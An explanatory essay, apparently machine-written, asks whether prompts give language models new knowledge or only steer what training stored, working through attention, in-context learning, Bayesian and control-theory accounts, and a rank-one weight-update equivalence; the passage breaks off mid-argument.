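# Can prompts supply knowledge to a language model, or do they only steer inference over existing parameters?

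## What prompts and parameters are, and what is in dispute

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters and the prompt. The parameters, also called weights, are billions of numbers set during training, before the model is put to use. The prompt, also called the context, is all the text used in the calculation, including instructions, pasted documents and earlier turns of the conversation.

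People who agree on every step of that calculation still disagree about how to describe it. Some say a prompt can give a model knowledge, while others say it can only direct the use of what training already put into the parameters. Much of the disagreement depends on details of the mechanism.

### From a prompt to the next token

Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, writes out the whole calculation as equations. Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are usually longer than a letter and shorter than a word, using a fixed vocabulary of roughly 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. It then looks up a vector for each token in a table learned in training. A vector is a list of numbers (4,096 in Meta's Llama 3). At this stage, "bank" has the same vector in a text about rivers as in one about loans.

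The vectors now pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between positions in the text, and a small network then transforms the vector at each position separately. The temporary values the layers compute are the model's activations. By the last layer, the vector for "bank" depends on the words before it.

Attention matters most here because it is how one part of a prompt affects what the model computes at another. For every token, the layer multiplies the token's current vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then scores the current token and each earlier one by how well their keys match the current token's query. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one, by raising *e* to each score and dividing each result by their sum. The layer then multiplies each token's value by its weight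 and adds up the results.

Krishnamurthy's toy example has three tokens with the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The query matrix doubles the first number of a vector, and the key and value matrices leave vectors unchanged. The third token's query is therefore (2, 1), its scores against the three tokens are 2, 1 and 3, and the attention weights are 0.245, 0.090 and 0.665. The weighted sum is (0.910, 0.755). If the first token is replaced by one whose vector is (0, 1), the result at the third position becomes (0.787, 1.000), although the third token and the matrices are the same. A real model runs many such attention heads in parallel in each layer, on vectors with thousands of numbers, but there too a change in the text changes the activations while the matrices stay the same.

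At the end, the model multiplies the final vector of the last token by another learned matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Krishnamurthy gives a hypothetical example with the prompt "The dog chased" and a vocabulary of three words. Scores of 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car" become probabilities of about 66, 24 and 10 per cent. The program picks one word at random with these probabilities, appends it and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

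### What training changes and what a prompt changes

Training runs the same calculation over a corpus that Krishnamurthy puts at between one and twenty trillion tokens. An optimisation procedure repeatedly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in the corpus. Fine-tuning changes the parameters further in the same way, often using a smaller and more specific set of texts or human preferences between answers. Once training ends, the parameters stay fixed.

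Krishnamurthy writes the probability of a prompted answer as p(y | P, x; θ), where y is the answer, P is the prompt material, x is the question, and θ is the model's parameters. Training sets θ, and the user chooses P and x.

A prompt leaves a physical record for as long as the conversation lasts. To avoid repeating work, software normally stores the keys and values of every token so far, which can take up several gigabytes for a long text, and every later token depends on them. But this record is separate from the parameters, and a new conversation starts without it. Krishnamurthy calls adaptation through the prompt "ephemeral and memoryless", in contrast to parameter updates, which persist for every later user.

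The word "model" can therefore mean either the parameters alone (the trained model) or the parameters together with the activations that the current prompt has produced (the running model). People often don't specify which they mean, but a claim about what "the model knows" can be true of one and false of the other.

### What both sides accept, and where they part

Both sides agree that a model's parameters stay fixed during ordinary use and that the model can still use new facts that appear in its prompt. *Limitations of Prompting*, a page from an Aalto University course on working with language models, states both points and gives the example of an election in March 2025 and a model whose training data ended that January. Training alone gives the model no reliable way to report the result. It can answer from a trustworthy news report pasted into the prompt, but repeatedly rewording the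 question without adding information does not produce the result.

Retrieval-augmented generation, a widely used commercial technique, depends on this. A search program finds relevant documents and puts them into the prompt ahead of the question, and the model draws on them to answer, without being retrained.

The dispute is over whether this amounts to the model gaining knowledge. On the steering view, a prompt only selects or directs what the parameters already hold. The news report is an input, and the ability to find the winner's name in it and repeat it came from training. On the supply view, a prompt can add knowledge, update it or create it for the length of a conversation. Part of the dispute is surely about what "the model" means. A prompt adds nothing to the trained model, because nothing in it changes, but the report plainly did change something about the running model.

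But agreeing on terms would still leave open several questions that experiments and proofs can help answer, such as whether examples in a prompt can teach a model a rule it did not learn in training, whether there are tasks that no prompt could get a model with a given set of parameters to perform, and whether a model can reason as freely from a fact in its prompt as from one it learned in training. Definitions also differ on the philosophical question of what knowing requires.

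Xu, Zhang and Liu (2025) apply the same division to prompt engineering in *Beyond Elicitation*, separating prompts that elicit what a model's parameters hold from prompts that provide what they lack. They examined three automatic methods that improve prompts by searching for better instructions. The resulting prompts each contained fewer than fifteen specific points of domain knowledge, by another model's count, and corrected few of the models' wrong answers. In their own method, a second model examines the errors, names the facts that seem to be missing and writes them into the prompt. Across fifteen knowledge-heavy benchmarks, this method scored about 6 per cent higher on average than the methods they compared it with.

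That is decent evidence that putting facts into a prompt helps more than polishing the instructions, but weaker evidence that the facts were new to the model. Xu and colleagues infer a gap in knowledge from a wrong answer, but a model can also answer wrongly because the prompt failed to elicit a fact stored in its parameters. Some of the added sentences may have helped the model retrieve facts it already stored.

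### The question GPT-3 left open

The modern dispute goes back to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3. At the time, researchers usually adapted a model to a new task by fine-tuning it on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Brown and colleagues showed that a large enough model could often do a new task after seeing a few demonstrations in the prompt, each pairing an input with its output, with no change to its parameters. They called this in-context learning.

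"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, leaves open whether in-context learning is really learning. A footnote says that the paper's terms take no position on whether the model learns new tasks when it is used or recognises patterns from training. A later section on limitations describes a spectrum from identifying a task the model has already met to picking up a skill from nothing, and suggests that GPT-3's place on it might vary from task to task. The ability to translate must have come from training, since a few examples can't contain a whole language. Using a made-up word correctly after seeing its definition, one of the paper's tests, looked more like a new skill.

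Krishnamurthy imagines a model that has never been trained to square numbers. The prompt pairs 2 with 4 and 3 with 9, adds one more pair, and then gives 7. The model answers 49, having inferred the rule from the examples alone. This doesn't settle the question for real models, because square numbers appear many times in the training data of any model trained on a large part of the internet. If a real model answered 49, the answer alone wouldn't show whether it had learned the rule from the three pairs, which researchers now call task learning, or recognised which familiar rule the pairs illustrated, which they call task recognition.

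Definitions of in-context learning have since diverged, and some favor one answer to the question. *Nested Learning* (2025) reports that the term originally meant the ability to use knowledge from pre-training to infer and perform a new task from context. That definition attributes the knowledge to pre-training before any experiment has tested where it comes from. The paper's own, more general definition is a model's ability to adapt to and learn from a given context. *In-Context Learning as Nonparametric Conditional Probability Estimation* (2025) gives a narrower, more mathematical definition. The prompt contains N examples, each pairing an input with the output of an unknown function f, followed by one more input, and the model has to approximate f at that last input without updating its parameters.

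*The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) defines in-context learning broadly, as any case in which earlier text non-trivially improves the prediction of later text. This includes following an instruction and many aspects of plain reading. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) measures something close to this by comparing how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th. A model can score well on this measure without demonstrations or a task in the usual sense.

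A neutral definition of in-context learning is improved performance on a task due to material in the prompt, with no change to the parameters. This definition covers the squares example under either explanation because it doesn't specify where the improvement came from.

### Five test cases

"Information in a prompt" can mean very different things, and an account that fits one may fail on another. Five cases cover most of these meanings.

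In Case A, a better-worded prompt brings out a fact the model learned in training. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, gave two models of about seven billion parameters the name of a country, as in "Text: Japan", followed by either the uninformative word "Label:" or the word "Capital:". With "Label:", Zephyr-7B produced the right capital 24.6 per cent of the time and Mistral-7B 11.9 per cent. With "Capital:", both reached 91.5 per cent. The word "Capital" contains nothing about Japan, so "Tokyo" must have come from the parameters. The prompt indicated which fact was wanted. Dang and colleagues describe this as providing "task knowledge", which shows how loosely the vocabulary is used even where nobody disputes the mechanism.

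The indication can be a vector instead of a word. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), researchers added a single vector to GPT-J's activations while the model continued an ordinary sentence about having visited a country. The continuation mentioned Rome for Italy and Ulaanbaatar for Mongolia, though nothing in the sentence indicated that a capital was wanted. The steering view is strongest in Case A, and people who hold the supply view can accept its account of that case without giving up their position.

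Case B is an invented fact. Suppose a user tells a model in a prompt that the harbour master of Quellmouth, a town that does not exist, is Oswin Tarrel, and then asks who the harbour master is. A model that answers "Oswin Tarrel" cannot have learned that pairing in training. It did learn almost everything else it needed in training, including English, what a harbour master is, and how to answer a question from a passage. Supporters of the supply view cite the name, and supporters of the steering view cite what the model had already learned.

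In case C, the prompt introduces labels only through examples. It might pair "the soup was wonderful" with "vark" and "we waited an hour for cold chips" with "plim", give several more such pairs, and finish with an unlabelled review. Since the labels are nonsense, the model has to get their use from the examples. But the model saw the distinction between praise and complaint constantly in training, so a correct answer might show only that it attached new names to a distinction it had already learned. A harder test would use labels that don't match any familiar distinction.

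Case D is the rules of an invented game. The prompt describes the board, the pieces and how they move, then gives a position from which the model must find a legal move, or a good one. The answer appears nowhere in the prompt, so the model has to work it out from the rules and can't just repeat a phrase, as it could in the harbour master case. Making the rules stranger can change how much the model relies on general skill from training and how much on the game's resemblance to chess or draughts.

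In Case E, the prompt contradicts the model's training by falsely saying that the capital of Japan is Osaka, then asks for the capital. The output shows whether the prompt or the training prevailed, but not why. A model that answers "Osaka" may be treating the claim as true, treating it as part of a story, or repeating a nearby word. Researchers who study such conflicts often call whatever the prompt states "contextual knowledge", as *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) does, but that is a technical label. On most accounts of knowledge, nobody can know that Osaka is the capital, because it isn't, even though the model may produce this answer from the prompt by the same process that produced the harbour master's name.

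## The view that a prompt only steers

*Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021), an early statement of the steering view, objected to the word "learners" in the title of Brown and colleagues' GPT-3 paper. It argued that GPT-3 often learns nothing from the demonstrations in its prompt, because its parameters already hold the ability to do many tasks and the demonstrations indicate which one to do. Reynolds and McDonell called this task location. Other writers have since described a prompt as a query to a database, as evidence in a probability calculation, and as a control signal for a machine. These descriptions sound similar but have different implications.

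### Locating a task already learned

Translation is the main example. A few pairs of sentences in a prompt can't teach a model to translate, so the ability must come from training. A prompt that identifies the task clearly enough should therefore work about as well without any example translations.

Reynolds and McDonell tested this on two of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, Babbage and Curie. They first repeated OpenAI's prompt format with zero, one and ten demonstrations. They then tried a bare layout, with "French:" before the sentence and "English:" on the next line. Another prompt presented the sentence as one that a "masterful French translator" translates flawlessly. The scores are in BLEU, which measures how closely a translation overlaps with a human one on a scale from 0 to 100.

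| Prompt | Demonstrations | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI's format | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Bare layout | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Bare layout | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Bare layout | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Masterful translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, the bare layout with no demonstrations beat OpenAI's format with ten, and adding ten demonstrations to the bare layout raised its score by a tenth of a point. On Babbage, only the masterful translator prompt beat OpenAI's format with ten. A single demonstration made the bare layout worse on both models. Reynolds and McDonell read the outputs and found that the model had often treated the lone example as the start of a story and carried its subject matter into the next sentence.

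This is good evidence that much of what looked like learning in OpenAI's results came from clarifying an unclear prompt, though it covers only one language pair and two models. OpenAI had reported 38.3 with 64 demonstrations on a model probably the size of Curie. That is higher than any score in the table, and Reynolds and McDonell could not fit 64 demonstrations into their own test, so many demonstrations may well add something that a clear instruction does not. Their one-demonstration scores in OpenAI's format were also seven to ten points below the published ones, and they could only guess why.

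Reynolds and McDonell proposed a way to test whether demonstrations do more than locate the task. When GPT-3 failed without demonstrations, it often did not attempt a translation and instead continued with another French sentence or a row of blanks for a student to fill in. If demonstrations only locate the task, excluding these cases should bring the scores for zero and 64 demonstrations close together. If a gap remained, the demonstrations would be improving the translations themselves. Reynolds and McDonell expected the gap to close but did not run the test.

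Reynolds and McDonell attribute the total failures to GPT-3 continuing the prompt in unintended ways. GPT-3 was trained on text by an enormous number of writers, so its probabilities cover all the ways any of them might have continued a passage. After "Translate French to English:" and a French sentence, one plausible continuation is more French, because the passage to translate might be longer than a sentence. A good prompt makes the unwanted continuations implausible. Ten demonstrations do this by repetition, and the bare layout does it by leaving an obvious gap after "English:". Reynolds and McDonell call any pattern that brings out an intended behaviour a signifier. The signifier "translate French to English" stands for an endless list of paired phrases, and the prompt doesn't need to contain any of them.

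They extend the argument to reasoning. The sentence "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" contains no information about any particular problem, yet it can improve the answer. On their account, GPT-3 already has procedures for working through problems, and the sentence leads the model to use one. The model may still carry out the procedure incorrectly. In one of their examples, the function f squares a number and GPT-3 is asked for f(f(3)). It splits the problem into steps but arrives at 27 instead of 81.

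Reynolds and McDonell don't go as far as saying that prompts only steer. They say that GPT-3 is "often" not learning from its prompt, and they recommend demonstrations for tasks that need a bespoke format. A newly invented format was not in the training data. The model may have assembled it from familiar pieces, but "locating" the task is then a rather loose description of what the model did.

### A database of programs

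In *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, the AI researcher François Chollet begins his illustration of the steering view with word2vec, a system Google researchers built in 2013 to represent words as vectors. They noticed that arithmetic on the vectors had meaning. For example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave a vector close to "queen", though nobody had trained the system to do this. Adding a single vector worked as a small function that turned almost any male noun into its female equivalent.

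Chollet thinks of a large language model as a much larger collection of such functions, which he calls programs because they are more complicated. The model learns millions of them in training, along with many facts, and a prompt works like a search query. Suppose the prompt is "rewrite the following poem in the style of Shakespeare", followed by the poem. Chollet calls the words "rewrite this in the style of" the program key, because they point to the program to run, and "Shakespeare" and the poem are its inputs. A slightly different wording points to a neighbouring program that behaves slightly differently, so people have to experiment with their prompts as they would with the keywords of a web search. Chollet also doubts that the model understands its instructions, because if it did, "rewrite" and "rephrase" should give the same result, since they mean the same thing.

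The image fits Case A very well. In the experiment by Dang and colleagues, "Capital:" was the key and "Japan" was the input.

But because Chollet separates the key from the inputs, his account allows some of an answer's content to come from the prompt, while the parameters supply the operation. If the user wrote a poem that morning about a lost dog, the dog in the Shakespearean version comes from the prompt. Case B works the same way. The key asks for an answer from the passage, the passage is an input, and the name of the invented harbour master, "Oswin Tarrel", passes from that input into the answer. Someone who holds the supply view could accept all of this and reply that the passage is the knowledge. On Chollet's account, however, a prompt still cannot add a new program.

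Even that denial is hard to maintain, because some programs take other programs as input. A Python interpreter is a fixed program that will run any Python program, including one written a minute ago. If training has produced something similar, a general ability to follow written rules, then the prompt can supply the rules of the invented game in Case D as input. The model then does something that no entry in the database was specifically for. One could still call this retrieval, in the sense that a computer retrieves its interpreter whenever it runs new software, but that would no longer settle whether the prompt supplied knowledge.

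Chollet also says that the database is continuous, so a query can land between stored programs and retrieve much more than training put in, some of it wrong. The parameters determine the model's output at these in-between points, as they do for every possible prompt, including one that contains tomorrow's newspaper. If that is enough for a program to count as already being in the model, no prompt could add anything, and no experiment could bear on whether prompts add knowledge.

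Chollet offers the database as one of several useful mental models and reports no measurements. The analogy gives no way to tell a key from an input when the two overlap. For example, "Shakespeare" is an input to the program, but it also has to call up a style stored in the parameters.

### Prompts as evidence

The Bayesian version of the steering view replaces the database with a calculation. Bayes' rule is a method for revising the probability of a hypothesis in light of evidence. It multiplies the prior, which is the hypothesis's probability before the evidence is seen, by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Rescaling the results so that they add up to one across all the hypotheses gives the revised probability, called the posterior.

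Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, asked why training on ordinary text should produce a model that can use demonstrations. They start from the fact that documents are coherent. A short biography, for example, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the next token well, a model has to infer from the opening lines what sort of document the text comes from. They call the sort of document a latent concept because the text never states it. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", the model infers the pattern of names and nationalities in the same way and predicts "Polish".

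In its simplest form, the formula is

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) p(c | x)

where x is the prompt, y is the answer and the sum runs over all the concepts c. The term p(c | x) is the probability of a concept given the prompt, and p(y | c) is the probability of the answer if that concept is the right one. Training fixes the set of concepts. The prompt changes only how much weight each of them gets.

Suppose the right concept starts with a probability of 0.01, and each demonstration is four times as likely under that concept as under the alternatives. The odds start at 1 to 99, and each demonstration multiplies them by four. After three demonstrations they are 64 to 99, a probability of about 0.39. The probability is about 0.72 after four demonstrations and about 0.91 after five. If the concept gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 and the alternatives give it 0.1, the five demonstrations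 raise the chance of a correct answer from about 0.11 to about 0.83. They do this by changing the probabilities of concepts the model already had, although from the outside the model looks as if it is learning a task.

The strongest claim of the steering view is that no amount of evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis whose probability starts at zero. If the concept in the example had started at zero, multiplying its probability by four would have left it at zero.

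The formula Xie and colleagues use replaces p(y | c) in the simple version with the probability of the output given both the concept and the prompt. The prompt is needed there because the concept "names followed by nationalities" doesn't by itself lead to "Polish". The model also has to read that the name is Marie Curie. So the prompt enters the calculation twice, once as evidence about the concept and once as the input to which the concept is applied, which is Chollet's division between key and inputs in mathematical form. Taken literally, the simple formula omits the second use, which matters most to the supply view.

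Xie and colleagues prove that selection works under stated conditions. After n demonstrations, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one is about exp(n·r), where r is the average logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities for a demonstration. In the worked example, r is −log 4, so five demonstrations shrink the relative weight by a factor of 1,024. As long as r is negative, the relative weight approaches zero as demonstrations are added. The proof is difficult because a prompt full of demonstrations doesn't read like an ordinary document. Biographies seldom go straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and each unnatural join adds noise to the evidence. With enough demonstrations, the model's prediction still becomes the best possible one, provided that each demonstration carries more information about the concept than the joins obscure. The theorem also assumes that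 the right concept is one of those in the training data.

They then built a small artificial language to check that assumption. They defined five concepts, each a set of probabilities for moving between hidden states that produce tokens, generated 1,000 documents containing about ten million tokens, and trained small models on them. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations, up to about 85 per cent for their largest transformer in the hardest setting. Extra demonstrations did not help a model trained on a single concept, and in-context learning failed when the examples in the prompt came from five new concepts.

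The last result is the cleanest evidence for the steering view in this literature, because Xie and colleagues generated all of the training text and knew what was missing from it. Nobody can be confident of that for a model trained on the internet. But a model trained on only five concepts doesn't need a general method for working out a sixth. The experiment shows that in-context learning can consist entirely of selection, but leaves open whether training on millions of different tasks produces something more. The introduction to *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025), a theoretical paper, includes both ideas. It describes in-context learning as a learning algorithm that the model acquires in training and then applies to the data in the prompt, and adds that new tasks must not be totally unrelated to the old ones.

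The effect of example order is also hard to reconcile with the theory. Independent pieces of evidence should have the same combined effect in any order, yet reordering the same four demonstrations in the artificial language changed accuracy by 10 to 40 per cent. GPT-3 is sensitive to order too. Some of this may come from the noisy transitions between examples, but a real model at best approximates Bayesian inference.

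A more basic problem with using Bayes' rule to argue that prompts don't teach is that Bayes' rule is a standard account of learning. A doctor who knows two hundred diseases and runs tests until she is almost certain that a patient has measles has only moved probability around a fixed list, but she has still learned what the patient has. If that counts as learning, Bayes' rule can't show that a model doesn't learn from its prompt. It does imply that a prompt can't add anything to the model's list, which is a severe restriction if the list has five concepts but almost none if it includes every rule a person could state in a paragraph.

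Nobody has listed the concepts that a real model learns in training. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) counts any latent information that helps with in-context learning as a possible concept, and names the question of how a model gets its concepts from the training text as a key challenge. Such a broad definition makes the theory easy to defend after the fact, since any success with a strange task can be taken as proof that the model already had the concept. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might handle some unseen concepts by combining a familiar meaning with a general operation such as copying or reordering. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026), which also assumes a finite set of tasks, argues that breaking a long new task into steps can let a model do it with skills it already has. A finite set of concepts and skills can produce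 a very large number of combinations, and people will disagree over whether a new combination counts as something the model already knew.

### Fitting the account to real models

The Bayesian account should also predict how quickly a commercial-scale model changes its answers as demonstrations are added to the prompt. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026, first posted in 2025) tested this in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, using models from Meta, Alibaba and Google with seven to nine billion parameters and a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta.

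They compared demonstrations with activation steering, another way of changing a model's behaviour. This technique changes activations directly and, despite its name, is not part of the steering view of prompts. A researcher records a model's activations on two contrasting sets of texts and subtracts one average from the other to get a vector that points from one kind of behaviour to the other. Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations in one layer pushes the model in that direction, whatever the prompt contains.

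Bigelow and colleagues propose that the two methods act on different terms of Bayes' rule. Demonstrations are evidence, and activation steering changes the prior. Because multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, the whole model fits on one line:

log odds of the concept = b + a·m + γ·N^(1−α)

Here b is the starting point, m is the strength of the activation steering and N is the number of demonstrations. The researchers estimate a, b, γ and α from the data. Every demonstration counts equally if α is zero, as in the worked example, but later ones count for less if α is above zero. With the same starting odds of 1 to 99, and γ set so that the first demonstration still multiplies the odds by four, the concept passes a probability of one half after three or four demonstrations when α is 0, and after about eleven when α is 0.5. Activation steering moves that crossing point earlier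 or later by an amount the equation predicts.

In one of their tests, the model labels sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but the demonstrations rotate the labels so that each word takes on the meaning of another. At first the model uses the ordinary meanings. As demonstrations accumulate, the probability of the rotated labels follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. Activation steering towards the rotated scheme shifts the curve so that the model needs fewer demonstrations. The equation's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the model's actual probabilities, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line match.

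Bigelow and colleagues estimated the four numbers from some strengths of activation steering and used them to predict the results at strengths they had held out. For the eight-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B, with up to 128 demonstrations in the prompt, the correlation between predicted and actual results averaged 0.98 over five sets of yes-or-no questions. The other models gave similar figures. The correlation was 0.87 on attitudes that the model already tended to express, where there was less room for change.

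Predicting hundreds of measurements this closely with four numbers is a real achievement, and it was not obvious in advance that demonstrations and activation steering add up in log odds. But these results are weaker evidence that prompts only select among fixed concepts. The held-out steering strengths were close to the ones used for fitting, and the tasks were the same. The equation describes averages over a hundred random sets of demonstrations, and the paper acknowledges that it fits the raw data less well. The exponent α does not come from Bayes' rule, under which the evidence in this setting would grow in proportion to N. It was added because earlier studies had found that models discount later examples. Many kinds of gradual learning would also be expected to produce an S-shaped curve, including learning in which a model builds a new rule as it reads.

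The equation treats the rotated label scheme as a concept the model already has, with a low prior, so the examples only need to provide evidence for it. That could be right, since three labels can be rearranged in only six ways, and text on the internet contains plenty of codes and swapped meanings. But Bigelow and colleagues describe the task as requiring the model to learn a new mapping between labels and meanings. Both descriptions are consistent with the same curve. Experiments that give demonstrations random labels come closer to distinguishing the two, because they change what the examples could teach while leaving the task recognisable.

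One remark in the paper does favour the steering view. Activation steering had no clear effect in some models, including Microsoft's small phi-4-mini. The researchers suggest, as one of several possible explanations, that a model can't be steered towards a concept it doesn't represent at all. This is the same idea as the zero prior, but here it is only a conjecture about why activation steering failed.

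### Prompts as control signals

Control theory is the branch of engineering mathematics behind autopilots and cruise control. It deals with systems that have a state, which changes over time, and a control input, which an operator sets to influence the state. For a car on cruise control, the state includes its speed and the input is the throttle. The engineer wants to know the car's reachable set, which is the set of speeds it can get to from its current state.

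*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) applies these definitions to language models. The state is all the text so far, and the control input is the text that a user adds. The parameters correspond to the car's engine and stay fixed throughout. At each step, either the user or the model adds a token. An output is in the reachable set of a starting text if some control input makes the model produce it; typing the output oneself doesn't count. The model is fully controllable if every output is reachable from every starting text.

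Bhargava and colleagues made their measurements in 2023, on models that are now small and old. They took passages from Wikipedia and searched automatically for a string of at most ten tokens that, when placed in front of a passage, would make a chosen token the most likely continuation. When the chosen token was the one that really came next in the passage, the search succeeded more than 97 per cent of the time. When targets were drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary, it succeeded a little under half of the time on one model. Some tokens that the model had ranked among the least likely became the most likely after four or fewer tokens were added. Bhargava and colleagues also derived limits on what a short prompt can do to a single attention layer.

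*Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023), an earlier and more abstract analysis, concluded that a well-trained model can be steered to any meaning, where a meaning is a class of sentences that count as equivalent. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) describes the assumptions behind this proof as idealised. Soatto and colleagues say that their analysis doesn't cover in-context learning, so it is weak evidence in this dispute.

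More recent work finds models less controllable. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) study conversations in which the user wants the reply to have some measurable property, such as a certain length or formality. They sample many user inputs, record which values of the property appear in the replies, and calculate how many samples they need. If formality has ten levels, for example, their formula gives 104 samples for 95 per cent confidence of seeing every level that occurs at least one time in twenty. They call controllability "surprisingly fragile" and find that it depends heavily on the model and the task, with models seldom controllable even on simple tasks.

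This doesn't contradict the 2023 results, because the two groups measured different things. Bhargava and colleagues searched for any string that would work, and a person would never write most of the strings such a search considers. Cheng and colleagues sampled from a chosen range of inputs and discarded outcomes that were too rare, so their method can exclude a reply that is reachable in principle but almost never turns up in practice.

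### Forcing an output and having knowledge

Reachability, or whether some prompt can get a model to produce a given output, is not a good measure of what the model knows. One prompt may get it to say that the capital of Mongolia is Ulaanbaatar, and another may get it to say Paris. Similarly, a piano can produce any tune given the right sequence of keys, but it is the person choosing the keys who knows the tune.

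The same goes for a search that starts from the desired token and looks for a string to produce it. One of the models in the 2023 study, Falcon-7b, has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so it takes 16 bits to single out one of them. A string of ten tokens can carry up to 160 bits, so the search could encode the answer in the string in a form no human reader would recognise. We therefore learn very little from a successful search about whether "Ulaanbaatar" came from the parameters or from whoever ran the search. By the same reasoning, a prompt that forces a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the right one.

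The control-theory account therefore supports the steering view less than its vocabulary suggests. Under its definitions, a news report pasted into the prompt and a meaningless string that happens to work are both control inputs. The definitions cover which outputs an operator can bring about, but not where the content of those outputs comes from.

A better test is to hold the prompt fixed and vary the question. In Case A, Dang and colleagues did this with the single word "Capital:" for every country. One word can't encode all those cities, so their result is much stronger evidence for steering than finding a separate string that worked for each country would have been. The same kind of test can give the opposite result. If we replace the harbour master's name in the prompt, Oswin Tarrel, with other names and the answer changes to match every time, the name is coming from the prompt.

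## The view that a prompt adds, updates or instantiates knowledge

Supporters of the supply view point to cases like the harbour master's name, where the content of an answer follows the prompt. They interpret these cases in one of three ways. The first is that a prompt can add information that the parameters lack. The second is that it can, in effect, update the parameters for the length of the conversation. The third is that it can instantiate knowledge, so that the running model has knowledge the trained model does not.

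### Ten bits that training could not supply

Suppose that the council of Quellmouth, the imaginary town in Case B, picks its harbour master by drawing one of 1,000 names from a hat the day after a model's training ends. The model's parameters cannot depend on the result of a random draw that had not happened yet. A model that sees the list of names but not the result will therefore be right one time in 1,000 on average, however large it is. An invented name would be a weaker example, because the model may have learned something from its training text about the names people tend to invent.

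A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Ten such questions can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, and identifying a name drawn at random from 1,000 takes log₂ 1,000, or about 9.97 bits. If the prompt states the name and the model always answers correctly, its answers carry all 9.97 bits, which could only have come from the prompt. If the model were right 95 per cent of the time, with its mistakes spread evenly over the other 999 names, its answers would still carry about 9.2 bits.

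Even small models can use new pairings from a prompt. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with about a billion parameters, on made-up dictionaries of up to 32 key-value pairs. With the dictionary in the prompt, the model gave the right value every time.

Someone who holds the Bayesian version of the steering view can fairly describe the prompt as selecting one of 1,000 hypotheses about the harbour master that the model started with, each with a small prior. They can't also say that the answer was already in the parameters, because in information theory, selecting one of 1,000 equally likely possibilities means receiving 9.97 bits. The argument about zero priors doesn't apply here, since softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero, and any name that the tokens can spell therefore starts with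 some chance.

A better reply is that a system can pass on information without knowing it. A photocopier passes on far more than ten bits per page, and nobody thinks it knows what is on the page. I think this reply works against anyone who infers knowledge from the bits alone, since counting them shows only where the information came from and how much arrived.

A model can do more than copy a name that was drawn from a hat and put in its prompt. If the prompt also names the mayor, we can ask which of the two surnames comes first in the alphabet. The answer isn't in the prompt, but it depends on which name was drawn. The model learned the alphabet and how to compare words in training, as the steering side will point out, but that knowledge is the same whichever name is drawn, so it can't explain why the answer varies. Experiments are needed to show how far this kind of use extends, from one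 name to a whole body of invented rules.

### A prompt as a temporary change of weights

Both sides accept that fine-tuning can give a model knowledge, because it changes the parameters. If reading a prompt had exactly the same effect as changing the parameters, it would be hard to explain why only fine-tuning supplies knowledge. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove an equivalence of this kind, and the main step is a few lines of algebra.

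In each layer of a transformer, the small network that follows attention starts by multiplying its input vector by a matrix of parameters, W. Suppose that attention produces the vector a when some part of the prompt is missing and a + d when it is present. The vector d is then everything that part of the prompt contributes at this point. We want a matrix U that we can add to W so that the layer computes the same thing without that part of the prompt:

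(W + U)a = W(a + d)

Subtracting Wa from both sides leaves Ua = Wd. One solution is

U = (Wd)aᵀ / |a|²

where aᵀ is the vector a written as a row and |a|² is the sum of its squared entries. A column multiplied by a row gives a matrix, so U has the right shape to be added to W. To check the solution, multiply U by a. The product aᵀa equals |a|² and cancels the denominator, which leaves Wd. The formula works whenever a is not zero.

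Take a matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), and let a = (1, 1) and d = (2, 0). Without the prompt material, Wa is (3, 3). With it, the input is a + d = (3, 1) and the result is (7, 3). To get U, we compute Wd = (4, 0), multiply it by the row (1, 1) and divide by 2, which gives a matrix with rows (2, 2) and (0, 0). The changed matrix W + U has rows (4, 3) and (0, 3), and multiplying it by the old input (1, 1) also gives (7, 3).

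Each row of U is a multiple of a, so U is a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind of change to a matrix. Many other changes to W would also turn (1, 1) into (7, 3), such as adding 4 to its top-left entry. Dherin and colleagues choose U because it is the smallest solution, measured by the sum of its squared entries (8, against 16 for the alternative).

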